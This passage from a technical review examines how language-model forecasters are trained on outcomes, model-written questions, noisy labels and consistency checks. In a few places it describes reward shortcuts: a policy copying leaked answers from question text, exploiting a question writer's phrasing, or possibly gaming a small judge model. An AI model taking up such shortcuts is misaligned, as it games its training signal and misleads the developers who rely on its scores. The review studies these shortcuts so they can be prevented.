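| Ye and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air; 1,028 events | Brier | 230 events, March to May 2026 | 0.731 | 0.626 |

The rows use three scales. The top two use the ordinary Brier score. Ye and colleagues add up the squared errors over all possible answers to a question, so their score can reach 2. Mantic uses Metaculus's baseline score, 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability given to what actually happened. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0, and a perfect forecaster scores 100. The rise from 38.6 to 45.8 means the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the true outcome went from 65% to 69%.

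Qwen3-32B had the larger relative gain of the two models on the ordinary scale. Its Brier score on the Metaculus questions fell by 27%, and its calibration error fell from 0.218 to 0.104. But it started from a low base, since always answering 50% would have scored 0.250. The trained DeepSeek model improved by 12%, to 0.190, but remained well behind Polymarket's prices, which scored 0.151 on the same questions. The DeepSeek score used the median of seven forecasts, while a model trained with a modified GRPO scored 0.192.

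A model can improve its forecasts somewhat by averaging several of them, without learning any outcomes. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues measured this effect by taking the median of seven forecasts from Qwen3-32B before it was trained on outcomes. On the Metaculus questions, the median improved the Brier score from 0.247 to 0.239, about an eighth of the gain from training on outcomes. On 500 questions generated from news, it made the score slightly worse, from 0.243 to 0.248, while the trained model scored 0.198. (The guarantee that averaging does no harm applies to the mean, not the median.) A judge that taught this model its own median would therefore have improved its forecasts very little.

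Mantic's experiment shows how much the gains from training depend on the evidence. A separate system researched each question before the model saw it, and the model expressed its forecast by combining scenarios for when the event might happen. Training added 7 points with this help but only 3 without it, and the model trained without help never reached the score that the untrained model achieved with it.

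This experiment warrants some caution because Mantic's training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025, starting before the test quarter and ending after it. The test questions were new to the model, but the research summaries and outcomes used in training could have taught it facts about the same events. Training a copy with random outcomes, like the control for Phi-4, would help measure how much the summaries contributed, but it wouldn't detect what the model learned from the outcomes of related questions.

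Mantic also looked for the combination of five forecasts that scored best on the test questions. The best combination contained two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. The trained model was about as accurate as the others but made different errors, whereas Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 made such similar predictions that combining them added little. Training a model on another model's judgement would tend to make their errors more similar.

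Developers can avoid the problem of overlapping dates by asking about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. In *FutureWorld* (2026), a system generates about 2,000 questions a day, stores the model's attempts and adds the rewards once the events resolve. Three open models improved over successive days of training. This method takes longer than training on past events.

### How a correct reward can still mislead

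Training on outcome rewards can make a model's forecasts too extreme if the algorithm divides advantages by the spread of rewards in their group, as the original GRPO does. When Turtel and colleagues trained this way, 39.3% of the model's forecasts fell in the lowest or highest tenth of the probability range, and many were exactly 0 or 1. In one case the model reasoned that an event was extremely unlikely and then gave it a probability of 0. Without the division, only 7.9% of forecasts fell in those two ranges.

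Ye and colleagues explain the mechanism. Suppose the evidence supports a probability b. Let σ₁ be the spread of rewards across the model's attempts if the event happens, and σ₀ the spread if it doesn't. With a large group, dividing by the spread pushes the policy towards a different probability, whose odds are

(b/σ₁) : ((1 − b)/σ₀)

With the Brier score and attempts close to a forecast p, σ₁ is roughly proportional to 1 − p and σ₀ to p, so the target odds are the odds of b multiplied by the odds of p. If a model correctly forecasts 70%, both odds are 2.33, and the algorithm pushes the forecast towards odds of 5.44, or 84%. The target rises with the forecast until the forecast reaches certainty. Majority-vote training also ends at certainty, even though here every reward comes from a real event.

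In tests on GLM-4.5-Air, Ye and colleagues found that the division worsened both the Brier and log scores but left accuracy about the same. None of the studies in the table use the division in their main results.

Removing it solved one problem for Turtel and colleagues, but some of the model's reasoning still turned into broken sentences or switched between English and Chinese. They added a scorer that penalized such text and could give a bonus for the quality of the explanation. This bonus is an exception to the general pattern because it rewards the reasoning regardless of the outcome. The experiments don't separate its effect from those of the other safeguards.

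### When outcomes seem to teach nothing

In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, an Oxford thesis that appeared online in June 2026, Levy (2025) questions whether single outcomes can train a forecaster efficiently. We never learn the true probabilities of real events, so Levy built a simulation from school mathematics problems whose answers lie between 25 and 75. A problem with the answer 60 stands for an event with a 60% chance. Levy trained copies of a small Qwen model (1.5 billion parameters) with three kinds of reward and measured how often each copy found the original answer.

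| What the reward measured | Example when the answer is 60 | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the true answer | Compare with 60 | About 75% |
| Distance from a random outcome | Compare with 100 (60% of the time) or 0 (40%) | About 65% |
| Format only | Ignore the number | About 67.5% |

The format reward contains no information about the mathematics, so it shows how well the model does without a useful signal. Training on random outcomes did no better, and Levy concludes that the noise was harmful in most cases. But results for random outcomes varied by about 2.5 percentage points between runs, as much as the gap between 65% and 67.5%. The comparison therefore shows a clear advantage for training on true probabilities, but does not clearly show that training on random outcomes is harmful.

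Levy also used the version of GRPO that divides by the spread. In the simulation, this would push an answer of 60 towards 100, which counts as wrong. Levy acknowledges in a note in the thesis's second version that this choice weakens the results on outcomes. In a separate experiment on real questions, models that received only outcome rewards ended up answering 50% to every question, which Levy attributes to noise at the scale of the experiment. The other studies did improve their models with outcomes, so noise doesn't always prevent learning, but it can make a small or badly configured training run fail.

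Levy's more successful experiment replaced outcomes with market prices. Small Qwen models read a news summary for each of 512 heavily traded Polymarket questions, and the reward compared their forecast p with the market price m:

reward = m·log(p) + (1 − m)·log(1 − p)

This is the log score that the forecast would get on average if the market price were the true probability. The smallest model improved from −1.66 to −0.42, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −0.62 from the same summaries. Eight of Levy's 1,024 summaries revealed the price or something close to it, too few to explain the difference. However, the evaluation also used market prices, so it measures how well the models learned to reproduce the market, and their accuracy on the events themselves is unknown.

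Of these experiments, this one is the closest to training on a judge's opinion, because a market price is itself a forecast. As with any judge, copying the price helps only if it is closer to the truth than the policy's own forecast. A heavily traded market combines the knowledge of many people who lose money when they are wrong, while a copy of a small Qwen model has no comparable advantage over the policy.

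### Five rewards with the same ideal answer

Even proper scoring rules, which all reward honest forecasts, can produce different forecasters. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b with five of them, using the same 7,076 questions and the same settings each time. Besides the log and Brier scores, they used the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²), and two rules from the beta family. A beta rule puts a weight w(q) on each probability q between 0 and 1 and charges these penalties:

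If the event happens: ∫ from p to 1 of (1 − q)·w(q) dq

If it does not: ∫ from 0 to p of q·w(q) dq

With equal weights, the penalty is (1 − p)²/2 if the event happens and p²/2 if it doesn't, which is half the Brier score. Beta(8,8) puts most of its weight near 50%, so forecasts of 2% and 5% get nearly the same penalty. Beta(2,8) puts more weight on low probabilities.

The results below come from 965 held-out questions. AUC is the chance that a model gave a higher forecast to an event that happened than to one that didn't, so it measures how well the model ranks events, regardless of the exact probabilities.

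| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error | AUC | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

Each row comes from a single training run, so small differences between rows may be due to chance. When the researchers repeated the log and Brier conditions three times, the log reward had a slightly better average Brier score and the two had the same AUC. The Brier reward still did better on information, while the log reward did better on bias and random variation. The effect of a judge reward would therefore depend on how training turned the judge's opinion into a number, as well as on whether the opinion was right.

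### What the model learns from its own reasoning

Much of the improvement in these experiments seems to come from correcting a general tendency to overestimate probabilities, which a model can do without understanding any single event better. In the scoring-rule comparison, reduced bias made up the largest part of the estimated gain for both the Brier and log rewards. Only 28.5% of the test events happened, and the trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained one did.

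A simpler method, an external calibrator, might achieve the same thing. It is a formula, fitted to past forecasts and outcomes, that adjusts a model's probabilities after the model gives them, for example by turning every 60% into 45%. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) recommends comparing outcome training with such a calibrator, using equal data and computation. A calibrator that keeps forecasts in the same order can't change the AUC, so it couldn't have produced the rise from 0.725 to about 0.740 (the average over the three repeated runs). That rise is evidence that the model got better at distinguishing events that happen from those that don't, though the improvement is modest.

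Ye and colleagues more directly separated the gains from better searching and better forecasting. They took the articles that GLM-4.5-Air had found before and after training and gave both sets to several models that couldn't search. With the same articles, the trained GLM model beat the untrained one by about 0.06 on their Brier scale. The articles found after training improved every model's score, including those of GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6, by 0.011 to 0.016. The trained model therefore searched somewhat better and forecast much better from the same articles. It also led by 0.035 when neither version saw any articles, so more than half of its forecasting advantage didn't depend on them.

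*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi and colleagues, 2026) also used the Brier score to reward a model that searches. The model's calibration improved by 30–40%, while its searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per attempt. The paper reports that the trained model finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, but their scores on 265 questions, 0.254 and 0.256, are too close to rank the two.

These studies show that a model's own reasoning can be useful training material when it is selected by outcomes. They don't show that the reasoning becomes sounder, since flawed reasoning that happens to produce a good forecast usually earns the same reward as a good argument. Xu et al. warn that rewarding a single outcome can encourage reasoning that merely rationalizes it. Lee and colleagues regard forecasts close to 0% or 100% as a likely sign that a model has stopped searching and reasoning properly. The length of the reasoning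 isn't a reliable guide to its quality either. With the spherical reward, gpt-oss-120b wrote about a seventh as much as with Beta(8,8) and had a slightly better Brier score.

The same experiments can't show that self-judgement works, because the model never scores its own attempts. Testing that would require comparing a model trained on its own rankings of its attempts with models trained on outcomes and on random rankings. The experiment with Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1 14B would have needed only one more copy of each model, trained on its own rankings. If self-judged rankings did no better than random ones, the model's judgement would have added nothing beyond exposure to the material.

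Turtel and colleagues warn in *Future-as-Label* that a judge with only the forecaster's information can pass on its own biases. One example is the tendency to overestimate how often events happen. Suppose a model gives 45% to each event in a group, and 28% of them happen. If the judge is a frozen copy of the model that reads the same articles, it will also expect about 45%, so it will give its best scores to forecasts of 45% and the error will remain. If the reward is based on outcomes instead, forecasts near 28% score higher on average, and training corrects the error.

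*Future-as-Label* doesn't test this argument, since it compares outcome training only with untrained models and repeated sampling.

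## When models write and resolve the questions

Training on outcomes takes thousands of questions with known answers, and people write too few of them. Developers therefore have language models write the questions and determine the answers. These models can read news published after the event, but they still make mistakes, and the forecasting model is trained on whatever answers they record, including the wrong ones.

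### From 745,000 drafts to 52,183 questions

Chandak and colleagues call their forecaster OpenForecaster and its training set OpenForesight. They started with about 248,000 English-language articles published between June 2023 and April 2025, mostly in *Forbes* and the *Hindustan Times*. DeepSeek-v3, a large model from a Chinese company, drafted three questions from each article. Meta's Llama-4-Maverick then checked the drafts, picked the best one from each article and rewrote wording that revealed the answer.

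| After this step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 drafts three per article | 744,963 |
| Llama-4-Maverick rejects invalid drafts | 295,274 |
| It keeps one question per article | 157,260 |
| It removes leaked answers | 150,500 |
| The pipeline drops unsuitable answer types, such as numbers | 62,279 |
| It drops events from before 2024 | 52,183 |

Llama-4-Maverick most often rejected a draft question because the article didn't clearly settle the answer. Although DeepSeek-v3 had instructions not to give answers away, over 40% of the selected questions contained the answer word for word. Rewriting and rejecting questions eliminated about 90% of these leaks, and a plain text search caught the rest. The whole training set cost about $2,200, or four cents a question.

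To test the filtering, Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B three times with the same settings. Its forecasts got worse after training on 30,000 unfiltered questions and better after training on 30,000 with only the leaks removed. Training on 10,000 questions with every filter applied produced higher accuracy and a better Brier score than either set of 30,000, in a third of the training steps. Those 10,000 all came from *Forbes*, so the choice of outlet may have contributed. *Curating the Future*, the paper's ICML 2026 version, attributes the harm from unfiltered questions to shortcuts.

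If the background to a question names the winner, the policy gets the highest score by copying the name and claiming to be certain. This leaked answer does damage because the policy then makes confident guesses on later questions that don't contain the answer.

Chandak and colleagues also gave Qwen3-32B the finished questions and their source articles, and it answered 95% correctly. This is good evidence that the articles support the recorded answers. It doesn't show that the questions were fair to ask before the event, since a question can have a correct answer and still reveal it.

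### Grading answers with a smaller model

OpenForecaster's score is adapted from the Brier score for questions with several possible answers, which adds up the squared errors across all of them. The forecaster gives only one name, with a probability q, so every other name counts as having a probability of 0. The Brier score is then (1 − q)² for a correct answer and q² + 1 for a wrong one, where the extra 1 is the squared error from giving the true answer a probability of 0. Subtracting the Brier score from 1 gives the scores introduced earlier, 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one, both of which are 0 when q is 0.

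One validation question asked which country would face a new 25% American tariff by 30 July 2025. The answer was India. Qwen3-8B never gave that answer, but its score improved during training as it became less confident in its wrong answers. Before training, it gave South Korea a probability of 85% and scored −0.72. Partway through, it gave South Korea 60% and scored −0.36. Later, it put 30% on its answer, which was still wrong, and scored −0.09.

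Training on this score alone made the model guess too rarely. It answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of attempts, because an unlikely guess scores only slightly better on average. A guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.01, against 0 for "Unknown". Chandak and colleagues therefore added a point for every correct answer, which raises the expected reward for that guess to 0.11. The bonus doesn't depend on the stated probability, so the model still maximizes its expected reward by stating its true confidence. With the bonus, "Unknown" fell to about 4% of attempts.

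All of this depends on the matcher, Qwen3-4B, which is half the size of the policy. The matcher is given the known answer, and the pipeline simplifies its task further by accepting only short answers, usually one to three words, which leaves the policy little room to add text that could sway the matcher.

For the final tests, Chandak and colleagues switched the judge to Llama-4-Scout, so that a policy could not benefit from having learned to exploit Qwen3-4B. The two judges agreed on about 97% of responses. The researchers also graded responses to 207 questions by hand and agreed with the models in over 95% of cases. These responses came from both the untrained and the trained policy, so the hand grading would probably have revealed widespread exploitation of the judge. The results support using a small same-family judge when it is given the correct answer.

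### Resolving questions with web agents

OpenForesight's questions come with answers, but a question that a model writes before the event has to be resolved later. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes and resolves questions, built at the forecasting company FutureSearch.

In late September and early October 2025, agents that could search the web worked through 2,500 news articles and company revenue forecasts and proposed 14,073 yes-or-no questions that would resolve by the end of the year. Other agents rated each question for quality, ambiguity and how easily an agent could resolve it. The researchers kept only questions with top marks on all three and removed duplicates, which left 1,499. Without web search, models wrote plausible questions based on outdated facts, such as whether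 a space mission would fly in 2025 when it had already moved to 2026.

In January 2026, three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro researched the answer to each question. When they disagreed, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 broke the tie. The system resolved 29% of the questions as yes and 71% as no, and annulled five because they had no valid answer.

An expert then carefully resolved a random sample of 100 questions and found four errors. Two answers were wrong, one in each direction, and two questions should have been annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. The expert thought three of the 100 questions should have been annulled in total, for an estimated annulment rate of 3.9% (1.1% to 8.4%). These estimates are the basis for the claims that about 96% of the questions are verifiable and unambiguous and that the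 system resolves about 95% correctly.

Bosse and colleagues compare their 3.9% with a historical annulment rate of about 8% on Metaculus, but the interval around their figure includes 8%. Outside forecasters rated 149 of the questions and considered 8% of them ambiguous or otherwise flawed, and another 17% trivial or uninteresting.

Checking a question by hand took 13 minutes on average, so resolving the full set this way would take about 325 hours. FutureSearch estimates in *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* that telling a good forecaster from a great one takes more than 1,000 hard questions, which helps explain the appeal of automation.

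Using three resolvers has limited benefit because they often seem to make the same mistakes. The Gemini agents disagreed on 8.7% of the questions. If their mistakes were independent, each would be wrong about 3% of the time, and a majority would be wrong on only about 0.3% of questions. The expert found errors on 4% of a small sample. Two of the three agents had identical prompts and disagreed on 70 questions, while each disagreed with the third on about 100. The tiebreaker can't correct a unanimous mistake, because it runs only when the agents disagree.

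Bosse and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro tends to accept search snippets at face value and, on its own, would not have annulled a single question. They also report that agents in general have trouble with databases that require filling in a form, and with proving that something didn't happen. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they took the lack of search results as evidence that the Treasury hadn't done so. That inference is unreliable for an administrative update, though it works for an event like a war.

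Gemini 3 Pro was also the best forecaster on these questions, with a Brier score of 0.134 against 0.149 for GPT-5. Gemini agents did most of the resolving, so errors shared by the resolver and the forecaster could have helped it, but they seem unlikely to explain the whole lead. If 2% of the labels were flipped, as in the sample, the two models' forecasts would have to differ by about 37 percentage points on those questions to account for it, with Gemini's always closer to the wrong label. With a higher error rate, a smaller difference would be enough.

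### What wrong labels teach a forecaster

Suppose a resolver gets a fraction e of its yes-or-no labels wrong at random. An event with a true chance p gets a yes label if it happens and the resolver is right, or if it doesn't happen and the resolver is wrong. The chance of a yes label is therefore

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = p(1 − 2e) + e

A policy trained with a proper scoring rule learns this probability instead of p. The table compares random flips with a one-sided error, in which the resolver misses a tenth of the events that happened but never reports one that didn't.

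| True chance | Recorded chance with 5% random flips | Recorded chance when 10% of real events are missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.8% | 1.8% |
| 30% | 32% | 27% |
| 70% | 68% | 63% |
| 98% | 93.2% | 88.2% |

Random flips push every forecast towards 50%, and more data doesn't help, because the policy learns the wrong probability more precisely. The effect is largest for events that are nearly certain or nearly impossible. A forecaster that gives 6.8% when it should give 2% overstates the risk more than threefold. But its expected Brier score against the true outcomes worsens by only about 0.002, so a developer who relied on that score would hardly notice the error.

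If labels are flipped at random, the forecasts keep their order as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. At exactly half, the labels contain no information. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) examines whether reinforcement learning in general has a noise threshold beyond which it fails, especially when models supply the rewards. It cites earlier work in which an imbalance between wrongly granted and wrongly withheld rewards led to severe collapse, and the model's outputs lost their variety.

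A developer who knows the error rate can correct for it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) tested this on mathematics problems by deliberately rewarding wrong solutions 10% of the time and withholding rewards from correct ones 20% of the time. With a correction based on those rates, Qwen and Llama models did better than with the uncorrected rewards, and about as well as with error-free ones.

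The equivalent for a forecaster is to replace each label y with (y − e)/(1 − 2e), where e is the error rate. At a 5% error rate, a yes counts as 1.056 and a no as −0.056. Averaged over the random flips, these values equal the true outcome, so forecasting the true probability again gives the best expected Brier score.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of e, and FutureSearch's interval for e runs from 1.6% to 9.8%. If 6.8% of events of a certain kind are labeled yes, the formula gives a true rate of 5.4% at the low end of that interval and an impossible negative rate at the high end.

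Free-text questions need a different calculation, because a wrong label can be any name. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that methods that estimate how often one label turns into another don't suit an open set of answers. Suppose 5% of the recorded names are wrong, and the policy almost never gives the same wrong name as the record. An answer with a 90% chance of being right will then match the record 85.5% of the time. The policy learns to be underconfident, and its forecasts shift towards zero instead of 50%.

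The assumption that the policy almost never gives the same wrong name is weaker if a similar model wrote the answers. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which studies tasks such as mathematics, tests both wrong answers that a model produced and wrong answers picked at random, such as a whole number up to 1,000. A policy will rarely match a random number, so the main harm is that its correct answers go unrewarded. A wrong answer from a similar model is more dangerous because the policy may make the same mistake and be rewarded for it.

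Forecasting questions carry this risk when reports are scarce and the resolver defaults to the outcome it would have predicted. Suppose an obscure regulator approves 40% of applications, but both the resolver and the policy treat approvals as routine. If the resolver records a yes whenever it can't find a decision, a forecast of 80% gets a penalty of 0.04 on those questions, while the accurate forecast of 40% gets 0.36. Scored against the real outcomes, the 80% forecast would have an expected penalty of 0.40, and the 40% forecast 0.24. If the same resolver also labels the test questions, the test will favor the less accurate forecast too.

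Different models share some biases. On FutureSearch's questions, each tested model's average forecast was between 37% and 42%, but only 29% of the events happened. The set included models from both Google and OpenAI, so choosing a resolver from another developer might not remove the bias. Clear reports of what happened would help more, because the resolver would have to guess less.

### Questions written with hindsight

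Even a correctly resolved question can mislead a model if the question's writer already knew the answer. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) set out the objections to questions written from news in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, and two of the group later worked on OpenForecaster. Their main concern is that journalists mostly report things that happened. When a company closes, for example, newspapers stop covering it, so a model that writes questions from later articles won't ask about the company's revenue in the following quarter. A forecaster could reasonably have been asked that question a year earlier, and the correct answer would have been zero.

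Articles also contain details that nobody would have thought to ask about in advance. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) used a model to write questions from daily news, and one was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset's questions are too specific in this way, though they acknowledge that the judgement is subjective.

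Dai and colleagues tried to prevent a bias towards yes by telling the model to write one question with the answer yes and then one with the answer no. This balances the number of yes and no answers, but the two kinds of question can still be worded differently. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could answer over 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. A policy trained on such questions could earn high rewards by learning the question writer's phrasing.

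Asking for a name avoids the imbalance between yes and no but introduces a different kind of hindsight. The question about who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025 implies that parliament would confirm someone by then. Suppose that in June there was an 80% chance of a vote by that date, and a 70% chance that Svyrydenko would win if it took place. Her chance of being confirmed in time was then 56%. But if all the training questions come from articles reporting a confirmation, the policy does best by assigning her 70%, so it never learns to allow for delays.

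Searching a question for the answer's exact words also misses some clues. One OpenForecaster validation question asked who would give Harvard a week to hand over records about its exchange visitors. The articles the model retrieved pointed to Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, who had previously given Harvard 72 hours. But the question's background mentioned that the secretary of state issues such directives. Before training, the model chose Noem. Later in training, it used this clue and correctly chose Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. The model had learned to read the question more carefully, which is a useful skill, but this helped here only because the question's writer knew the answer.

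Paleka and colleagues also point out that a model that knows it is being tested on past events can sometimes deduce the answer from that fact. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a developer puts the question to a model in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question has already resolved, the answer must be no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions Halawi and colleagues used had resolved early in this way. They propose using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test, which leaves fewer questions to test on.

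Search is another source of leakage. Search engines often get dates wrong, and even correctly dated results can reflect later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020, the results were mostly about American politics because of the 2021 attack on the Capitol. Chandak and colleagues avoid wrong dates by using a fixed news archive. But the Qwen3 search model they use to choose articles from it was released in 2025 and may have learned which 2024 articles turned out to matter. Paleka and colleagues suggest using older search models or simple word matching, though this gives worse results.

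Late reporting can leak answers even when a forecaster reads only archived news. OpenForecaster reads articles published at least a month before a question's resolution date, which is usually the date of the source article. Chandak and colleagues had Grok 4.1 Fast look up when the answers to their test questions first became public, and only about 70% of the dates were within a month of the recorded ones. For some of the other questions, the forecaster could have read the answer in the news. The researchers removed test questions whose answers were public before May 2025, but considered the check too expensive to run on the training set.

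Writing the questions before the event avoids most of these problems. Turtel and colleagues imitate this with a frozen news archive. FutureSearch did it in real time, and the share of its questions that resolved yes was close to the roughly 30% on Metaculus. Its questions still followed some predictable patterns. Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a question asked whether a large institution's announced plan would happen within three months, the answer was almost always no. A policy could learn that rule without understanding much about the institutions, although the rule also seems to be true of the world.

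### Harder questions from the forecaster's own failures

Questions about the next day's events test foresight and provide quick feedback. In *Evolving with Open Worlds*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) built EvoForesight, a system that reads 125 websites a day and writes such questions. It produces some by filling in templates from public calendars and schedules, while Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, proposes others from the news. In the researchers' own evaluations, Codex also looks up the outcomes and scores the forecasts.

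The answers appear online within a day or so, which would spoil any further training that involved searching. EvoForesight therefore has one team of agents collect evidence while a question is open, and stores what they find. It then trains only the agents that turn the stored evidence into a forecast. These agents can practise on the same question many times without seeing the answer.

The system also groups resolved questions into categories such as market prices and rankings, calculates how often it was wrong in each, and writes instructions for producing more questions like the ones it found hardest. In one example, the new instructions changed the question from who would win a women's weightlifting final to what the winner's total would be in kilograms.

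The new questions were harder. Accuracy fell from 60% to 53%, and the Brier score rose from 0.52 to 0.58. Some of the extra difficulty could be noise, since questions that nobody can predict also produce a high error rate. But the set can't consist entirely of such questions. Chen and colleagues note that the forecaster's confidence still distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones about as well as before (an AUC of 0.68 both times), which it couldn't do if the answers were pure chance.

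Chen and colleagues tested the parts of the system separately. The Brier scores in the table come from different sets of questions, so they can't be compared between rows.

| What they added | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on outcomes | Two models before and after | Accuracy up by 1.3 points on each |
| Fine-tuning on successful forecasts | GLM-4.7-Flash before and after two rounds | Brier score from 0.651 to 0.630 |
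| Written lessons from past forecasts | No lessons, or lessons from 262 forecasts | Brier score from 0.135 to 0.122 |
| Harder questions | Fine-tuning with and without them | Brier score 1.6% lower, AUC 2.7% higher |

The harder questions helped only a little. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain came from targeting the forecaster's weaknesses and how much came from using harder questions in general. A set of equally hard questions chosen without looking at the forecaster's errors would have tested this.

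In the reinforcement learning, an attempt earns a reward of 1 if the answer it gives the highest probability turns out to be right and 0 otherwise, so the reward does not depend on the stated probability itself. Chen and colleagues nonetheless report that numeric forecasts improved much more than accuracy did, and argue that accuracy is too coarse to show small changes in belief. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded only accuracy, calibration worsened so much that their adapted Brier score fell below zero. The two results are hard to reconcile without knowing more about why EvoForesight's numeric forecasts improved.

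In EvoForesight, only the written lessons rely on a judge that doesn't see the outcome. A model grades each step of the search against a checklist, and the system turns the most useful steps and the recurring mistakes into advice for later forecasts. Chen and colleagues hide the outcome from this judge because a correct forecast is an imperfect sign of good reasoning. Lessons from the first 88 forecasts accounted for more than half of the total improvement (0.007 of 0.013). The policy's weights don't change, so poor advice is easier to find and remove than a bad habit learned in training.

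EvoForesight's forecaster also ranked first for three weeks in August and September 2026 on FutureX, an outside leaderboard that scores forecasts of real events. That ranking is better evidence than results on questions the system wrote itself. The paper describes its lead as a rating improvement of up to 195%, but the percentage means little because zero on this kind of scale is arbitrary.

### Changing the writer or the resolver

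No published experiment appears to vary the size or family of the model that writes or resolves the questions while keeping the forecaster and the rest of its training the same. So nobody seems to have shown whether a forecaster learns less from questions written or resolved by a model like itself.

Some of OpenForecaster's results come close to a comparison of question writers. For the validation questions, Chandak and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-v3 with OpenAI's o4-mini-high, which cost about ten times as much and followed the instructions better. About 40% of the articles yielded a usable question, compared with 25% for the training set before filtering by date. But the validation articles came from a different newspaper, and the researchers didn't train a policy on each model's questions and compare the results.

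One experiment compared questions written by people with questions written by a model. One copy of Qwen3-8B trained on 20,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction-market site Manifold, and another trained on 20,000 free-text questions that a model wrote from *Forbes* articles. On free-text questions, the adapted Brier score rose from −0.009 to 0.004 after training on the Manifold questions and to 0.086 after training on the model's. On yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, only the Manifold questions helped. Each copy improved mainly on the format it had trained on, so the comparison is little evidence of whether people or models write better questions.

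Chandak and colleagues also trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on OpenForesight, and all of them improved. The largest gain they describe was 25 percentage points in accuracy, for Llama-3.1-8B. This model started from a low level and had no earlier reinforcement learning, which is a simpler explanation for its gain than its having the same developer as the model that checked the questions.

The closest evidence on resolvers is FutureSearch's comparison of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. One question asked whether the US transport department would list any new road-safety grants on its website between October and December 2025. Gemini resolved it from the current page because the page's last update fell within that period. Depending on the prompt, Opus either found archived copies of the page from the right dates or recognized that it couldn't verify the answer. The choice of resolver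 therefore affects some labels. To measure how much it affects a forecaster, a developer would have to train the same policy on each resolver's labels and test every copy on outcomes that people had checked.

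## Judging forecasts against one another before the outcome is known

A model that gives both an event and its opposite a 60% chance is wrong about at least one of them. Forecasts can also reveal errors when they differ from other models' forecasts or change while the question is still open. Developers can use all of these signals before the outcome is known, even on questions that won't resolve for years.

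### Putting a price on a contradiction

Suppose a model gives the Democratic and Republican candidates each a 60% chance of winning a presidential election, even though only one can win. If the model had to bet at its own odds, a trader could sell it two tickets at 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the Democrat wins and the other paying $1 if the Republican wins. The trader would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1, so she would make at least 20 cents whoever won. Economists call such a guaranteed profit arbitrage.

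Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use the trader's profit to measure inconsistency. Their trader replaces each forecast p with a new one, p′, and receives this payment:

If the event happens: log(p′/p)

If it does not: log((1 − p′)/(1 − p))

The self-resolving market described earlier uses the same rule, with the last report in place of the outcome. The arbitrage measure is the largest total profit that the trader can guarantee by choosing new forecasts. In the election example, she does best by lowering both forecasts to 50%. If either of the two candidates wins, she loses 0.182 on the forecast for the winner and gains 0.223 on the other, for a profit of 0.041. If a third candidate wins, she makes more.

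A model fails a check if the profit is 0.01 or more, which is about what the trader could make from forecasts of 50% for an event and 60% for its opposite. The measure is stricter for forecasts near 0% or 100%. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also add up to a total ten points away from 100%, but the trader could make 0.057 from them.

Paleka and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview. They asked logically related questions one at a time, so a model could not see its other answers. The questions came from two sets, one with 242 from Metaculus and Manifold and one with 1,000 that a model had written from news articles. All had resolved by late August 2024, so the researchers could compare each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score. In the table, P(A) is the forecast for event A, and a positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters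 were also less accurate.

| Check | What the forecasts must satisfy | Correlation with Brier score, forecasting sites | Correlation with Brier score, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A in other words) | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
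| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
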